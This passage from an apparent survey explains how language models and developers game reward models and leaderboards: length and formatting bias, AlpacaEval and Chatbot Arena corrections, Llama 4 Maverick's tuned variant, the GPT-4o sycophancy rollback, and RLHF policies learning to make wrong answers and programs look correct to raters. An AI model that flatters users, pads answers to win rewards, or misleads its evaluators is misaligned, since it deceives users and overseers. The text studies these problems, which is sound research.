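| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain at fixed length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length-only reward |
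|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

Language models simulating human judges produced the win rates. These judges may favour length, but that alone can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

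The reward models learned a stronger preference for length than the training data showed. The preferred response was the longer one in only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt was 0.55 to 0.72. The models' predictions remained uncertain for most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

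Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, the policy's answers became shorter than before training and won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

### Length control in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a public benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a fixed set written by GPT-4 Turbo and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The developers did not control for length at first, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data the developers analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's biases to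 an extent that would probably not have worked on people.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how length affects preference scores by asking models to answer either as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, standard, verbose | Length-controlled win rate: concise, standard, verbose |
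|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 percentage points. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail also raised its score from below Mixtral's score with the standard prompt to well above it.

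To control for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted chance that m wins is

σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models, and φ is the weight on length, fitted separately for each model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

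The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero, which removes the length term. Suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.5, φ is 1 and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. If we ignore the instruction term, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.76), or 57%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.5), or 38%.

Length control also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is moderate, with a p-value of 0.07. Several open models trained on preferences fell in the ranking, including one that combined DPO with best-of-16, whose win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older version of GPT-4 that gave shorter answers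 rose 20 places.

The length correction created a new way to game the benchmark. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of the length coefficient, φ, reduced this to 12.2% with almost no effect on normal models.

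### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes have a similar problem. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena described a correction that adds features of style to the Bradley–Terry fit:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4 )

The features z are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' combined total before rescaling, so lengths of 40 and 20 tokens count as much further apart than lengths of 520 and 500. The fit estimates the weights γ and the models' scores s together, and the scores s give the style-controlled ranking.

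In the LMSYS fit, length had a weight of 0.249, so an advantage of one unit on the rescaled feature raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. The formatting weights were only 0.019 to 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers usually contain more lists and the weight for lists then included part of the effect of length. In the August 2024 ranking, controlling for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

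Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. These corrections cover only the features that someone chose to include.

### When longer answers are better

Controlling for length can also discount real improvements in quality. Suppose one model wrote all the longer medical answers in the first example, and a style-controlled fit had estimated a length weight of 0.85 from other models' comparisons. The fit would attribute the model's 70% win rate entirely to length and rate it level with its rivals, even though its answers were more complete. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step explanations, which make an answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues note that their method assumes users want to compare answers as if they had the same length.

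AlpacaEval agreed better with Chatbot Arena's human rankings after length control, which shows at most that its GPT-4 judge valued length more than the Arena voters did. Those voters may also overvalue length, so the closer agreement doesn't establish that the correction removed more bias than value.

Tests with known right answers avoid this difficulty. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Huang and others in which removing the length component from 33 reward models raised their average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 3.11 points. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues retested that correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer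 models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. This second correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n, which chooses among responses to the same prompt. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose a more precise target for reward models, which may value length where it helps but should not prefer a wrong answer to a right one because of extra length. They tested this on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171) and a verbose right answer (477). An older reward model could hardly tell the right answer from the wrong one when the right one was concise, but often picked the right answer when it was verbose. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove length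 bias, were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the right one was verbose.

Fein and colleagues then averaged the network's internal activations separately for verbose and concise correct answers, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction representing verbosity. Removing the part of each activation along that direction reduced the bias in both kinds of model without making them less accurate on concise answers.

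Policies can also improve without their answers getting longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. That gain was comparable to or larger than ordinary GRPO's, so most of the extra tokens were unnecessary for success on that benchmark.

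### Which features models overvalue

Comparing naturally long answers with short ones cannot isolate the effect of length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model to rewrite answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. They tested length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, using 100 questions for each feature. Three people, four reward models and three language-model judges evaluated each pair of answers.

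The reward models' strongest preference was for lists. They chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too, but more than half for jargon and vagueness.

The reward models' training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two responses contained lists, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. As with length in Singhal and colleagues' study, the reward models seem to have turned a slight imbalance into a strong preference.

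Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new pairs that kept the original winning answer and added the unwanted feature to the losing one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell sharply for jargon and vagueness but by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The new pairs had lists added only to losing answers, so the reward models probably learned to penalise lists even where people like them.

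Tests of reward models can encourage the same overcorrection. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, where many reward models do little better than guessing when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on these pairs, so the test is informative only alongside pairs in which the longer answer is better.

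### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They did four runs at each of two penalty strengths and four without a penalty. The stronger penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens on average. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels.

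Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty shifted optimisation from length to confidence. Expressions of doubt lengthen an answer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to give them lower scores. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer included an expression of uncertainty. The experiment does not rule out that shorter answers also lowered accuracy directly by leaving less room for reasoning.

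A fixed test set can't reliably detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model can lead to a real improvement with one reference policy and a decline with another, even though its results on every such test are identical. This holds even if the evaluators know the true quality of every response in the test set. They recommend optimising at least two different reference policies against the corrected reward model, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published studies of bias correction they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared without another growing.

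### A verbal habit traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in a deployed product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase became more obvious with GPT-5.4. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

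OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The words probably began as a harmless part of a playful style, much as length accompanied completeness in the medical example. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a model trained on comparisons, so the result is evidence about learned style rewards in general.

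The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reused some of the model's outputs as examples to imitate. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and showed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

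## Selecting and tuning models for a public voting leaderboard

Developers also optimise for a score based on public votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from Model A and Model B, and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the pair and shows the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't favour a model for its reputation.

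A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale. A model's rank also accounts for uncertainty in the scores, so two models with similar scores can share a rank. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the site in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), when it had collected 240,000 votes, and found good agreement between the crowd and expert raters. By June 2026, the company behind the site, now called Arena, counted more than 82 million votes.

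A high score is valuable to a developer. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in April 2025 that billions of dollars of investment depended on judgements based on these scores (*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). Competition for first place was close, and in November 2024 a Google model took the lead on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. A developer can climb the ranking by making a model more capable, but also by tuning it to what voters like or testing many versions and publishing the best result.

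### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the launch text, which Willison reproduces, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, as the site was then called. That score ranked second on the leaderboard, but it belonged to "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one whose weights anyone could download.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives the example of a user who asked what time it was and received bulleted options, bold text and emoji.

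LMArena also tested the released model, and AI News reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were all months old. The same developer made both versions and the same public voted on them, so the drop shows how much tuning can affect a rank, though not how much of the experimental version's lead came from length, formatting, tone or better content. Style control would have adjusted for length and formatting, but not for emoji or a chatty manner.

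Meta said that it often tries out different variants and had optimised this one for "conversationality". A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results, according to Neowin. LMArena said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". Whether Meta broke a rule is therefore debatable, but its launch text promoted a model using a score that a different version had achieved.

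### Private testing of many variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard, covering 243 models and about two million battles. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. From January to March 2025 the team also collected 5,864 battles itself, asking each anonymous model who had made it. The team attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta tested its 27 in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

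These counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate their origin, and 14 private models could not be traced to any developer. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, so other developers may have tested just as heavily at other times.

Developers saw the results of these tests privately and could choose which model to release and have listed. Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. An older version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* does say that developers can test unreleased models anonymously. But the policy had not spelled out that they could test many variants at once, and LMArena promised in the same reply that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may do so.

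LMArena also denied favouritism, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Their counts can't confirm this, because laboratories that develop few models would have few to submit even if they knew about it.

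### The best of 27 equal models

Publishing only the best result applies best-of-n selection to whole models, and it inflates the score even when every variant is equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, each with a true score of 1300, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of 27 standard normal draws is 2.00 on average, so the highest measured score will be about 1320, which is about 20 points too high.

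| Variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it can change a model's rank where scores are close. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

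LMArena objected that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped. They do, and if these are the usual 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. But Singh and colleagues' argument holds even if the gap is ordinary noise, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from noise. They also tested two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one version more than the other.

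The inflation shrinks as each variant receives more votes. If the models are equally strong and there are no ties, about 1,200 votes per variant give a standard error of 10 points, and 3,000 votes give 6.3 points. With 3,000 votes each, the top score among 50 equally strong variants is inflated by about 14 points. LMArena's simulation of the same case gave about 11 points.

Singh and colleagues reported far larger effects from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the plotted gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. Noise alone would inflate the best of ten scores by 100 points only if each variant had received about 30 votes. The evidence therefore favours LMArena on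 the size of the statistical bias, although the bias is real.

### Fresh votes and real differences

New votes remove the inflation because the luck in the winner's earlier votes does not carry over to them. If the leaderboard discards the 1,200 votes the developer used to choose the variant and collects new ones, the expected score returns to 1300. The new score can still be wrong, but it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

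If the leaderboard instead adds new votes to the old ones, the inflation shrinks gradually. It halves to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and falls to 2 points after 10,800. LMArena is right that continued testing eventually removes the bias, but a company may announce its score on launch day, when the bias is greatest.

The result changes if the variants differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement again has a standard error of 10. The measured scores have a standard deviation of 22.4, and the highest-scoring of the 27 variants is about 45 points above the average. About 9 of these points disappear when new votes come in, but the other 36 remain because voters prefer the variant that the developer selected.

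Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several scores is higher on average than a single score. This would also hold if the variants differed and every score were measured perfectly, in which case the published score would be accurate. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

A model's advantage with voters can be real and still come from gaming. If one variant wins because it adds emoji and headings, collecting more votes will only confirm its score. Retesting corrects for luck, but not for a difference between what voters reward and what users need. If voters consistently liked the experimental Maverick's style, retesting would not have corrected its score.

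### Unequal access to battle data

Battles also show developers what Arena users ask. A developer that serves its own model receives all the prompts sent to it, while one whose model runs on a third party's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. More private variants bring in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

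"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%. It also reported that single models from these companies had appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Selection tends to inflate these peak rates, because each is the highest of many daily estimates based on about 150 battles each. The shares of total data are better evidence of a lasting imbalance.

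LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave its own as 40.9%. The gap comes mostly from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights but more restrictive terms, such as Llama. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that the largest laboratories often had several of the best models.

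Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Most prompts were new, but their topics and style may still have been familiar.

### Training on arena data

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU.

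| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because large companies have more data and the researchers did not try to find the best mixture.

LMArena replied that the test is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself because no people voted. Singh and colleagues had justified using ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and the site's human rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models need not hold for a model trained to do well on the test. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a small Llama model came close to the top of a later version of ArenaHard by manipulating the judge. Singh and colleagues' experiment therefore shows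 that arena data help with arena-style prompts when a language model is the judge, but not how many places a developer would gain with human voters.

A flat MMLU score does not prove that the model overfitted, either, because answering open-ended questions well and recalling facts are different skills, and arena data might improve the first without affecting the second. A better test would use open-ended prompts from people who have never visited the site. If the model improved on those too, the training would have taught it something generally useful.

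### Manipulated votes

All of these effects can occur even when every voter is honest. Singh and colleagues also review studies of dishonest voting, which is a case of adversarial Goodhart. In one of these studies, Huang and others (2025) found that people could recognise supposedly anonymous models from their answers and vote for a chosen one at low cost.

The site's defences include bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address, and the removal of votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter added in September 2025 that removes votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. In January 2026 the company began to apply its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly. There may have been few bad votes to remove, or the filters may have missed some. Outsiders cannot easily tell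 which, because the company filters its datasets before releasing them.

### Arena's current rules and owners

The academic project behind Chatbot Arena became a company in 2025 and changed its name from LMArena to Arena in early 2026. Its legal name is Arena Intelligence Inc. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, the company raised another $200 million in October, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

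Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. It promised to stay neutral when it became a company, but it has a commercial reason to keep good relations with the developers it ranks. Its ranking code is open and it releases part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which close the gap that Maverick exposed. The leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks. For a model not yet released, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

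The rules on private testing have changed less. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every result permanently and to set a strict limit on the number of variants tested, for example three per developer at a time. Arena still lets developers test multiple variants, with no stated limit other than its own capacity, and gives them the results privately. Developers can also withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but they can't withdraw a public one.

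Since September 2025, Arena has partly addressed selection by marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes". In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, but only for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The adopted rule covers more models but sets no number. It also does not require Arena to discard the earlier votes, so some inflation could remain after the label disappears.

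Two other complaints led to clearer changes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. They showed in simulations that retiring models while users' prompts change can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking, because a retired model's score reflects only the older prompts. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It also used to show public models in battles more often if they had higher scores, and still did so in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), but its current policy gives them roughly equal chances, with adjustments.

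### Does a high rank mean a more useful model?

The evidence on this is mixed and mostly indirect. Chiang and colleagues found in 2024 that voters agree with experts, but that was before the largest efforts to optimise for the site came to light. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if voters had chosen between the two answers at random. In one example, the voter preferred an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. But Surge AI sells a competing source of human judgements, and even careful people often disagree when comparing two nearly equal answers.

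Arena's data from 2026 show that votes can depend on things other than the answers. In May the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit, just as style control adds terms for length and formatting.

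In June the company launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files or ask the model to try again. In October it added an index of failures, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Voters who compare two answers may not notice these failures.

These measures can reward the wrong behaviour too. Until September 2026, Arena's score for steerability (how well a model responds to correction) counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model therefore had to make mistakes to earn any credit, and making more gave it more chances. Arena now scores every reply that it can judge. In October it made a similar change to a score for command-line use, and it now uses a language model to judge which commands failed because of the agent's mistakes.

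A more direct test of usefulness would randomly assign people models of different ranks to use in their own work, without naming the models, and measure how much they finished and how many errors remained in it.

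## Training on the approval of people and simulated audiences

Developers can also use their users' reactions as a training reward, as OpenAI did in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking users' approval through unwarranted agreement or praise. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

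### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025 and gave details of the training and the review before launch.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

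Changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.12. Moving 5 percentage points of weight to user feedback reduces that lead to 0.05. A second such change puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.02, and training then makes flattery more likely.

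OpenAI suspects that something similar happened. In an early assessment, it said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable responses. It did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

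OpenAI's account of the review process is firmer, because it describes the company's own decisions. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results suggested that users liked the model. However, flattery could raise these measures, just as it could raise the new reward.

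Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

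OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback. It published no sycophancy rates from before or after the rollback and did not say whether later models would keep the thumbs signal.

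### Do people prefer agreement to accuracy?

Researchers at Anthropic had already found signs of this preference in human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the responses in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, for 23 features. They then used logistic regression to find which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also increased that chance.

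They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each one, the model compared a response that endorsed the user's mistake with one that corrected it. When the correction gave no explanation, the model preferred the endorsement 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time.

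The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. People wrote the bare corrections without any detail, whereas each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under another preference model, so the result may partly reflect the usual bias towards longer and more polished text. Sharma and colleagues also showed the endorsements and the explained corrections to crowdworkers, who could not look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

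Best-of-n sampling against this preference model, with up to 32 samples, made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning against the same model, however, the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed too.

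Sharma and colleagues then added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the preference model scored it, and best-of-n chose less sycophantic responses. The preference model could therefore detect some of the sycophancy that its ordinary scores did not penalise.

### Newer measurements

Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a language model judge both how valid each user's claim was and how far the response agreed with it. The model's judgements matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test cases. The team applied the judge to three sets of human comparisons. The newest, Community Alignment, was designed for studying differences in values and has annotators from five countries.

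| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often, but not always, strongest where agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, when the claims were invalid and concerned morals or relationships, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3 points. Who judges and what they are asked to judge also matter, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

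As with length, optimisation can magnify a weak preference. When two responses in HH-RLHF differ in agreeableness, the more agreeable one wins 59% of the time. If a reward model could detect only agreeableness, the closed-form optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response over the other by about 35. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of less than 3. A real reward model also responds to other features, so these figures show only how sensitive the outcome is to a small imbalance.

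Automated judges can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. They used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values made the model agree inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so this is evidence that a badly chosen rubric can cause sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do.

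Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models with no further training. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode included more personalisation, in the form of letting users choose a personality. That is different from giving a model the user's profile, but the effect of profiles is a reason to test personalised versions separately.

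### Approval without accuracy

Besides sycophancy, a policy can win approval for a wrong answer by making it look right, as happened with some of the model judges described earlier. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers look right to people.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgements.

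Wen and colleagues used PPO to train the policies, which had about 7 billion parameters. For question answering, they tried one reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

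| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column shows the raters' false-positive rate on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. This rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

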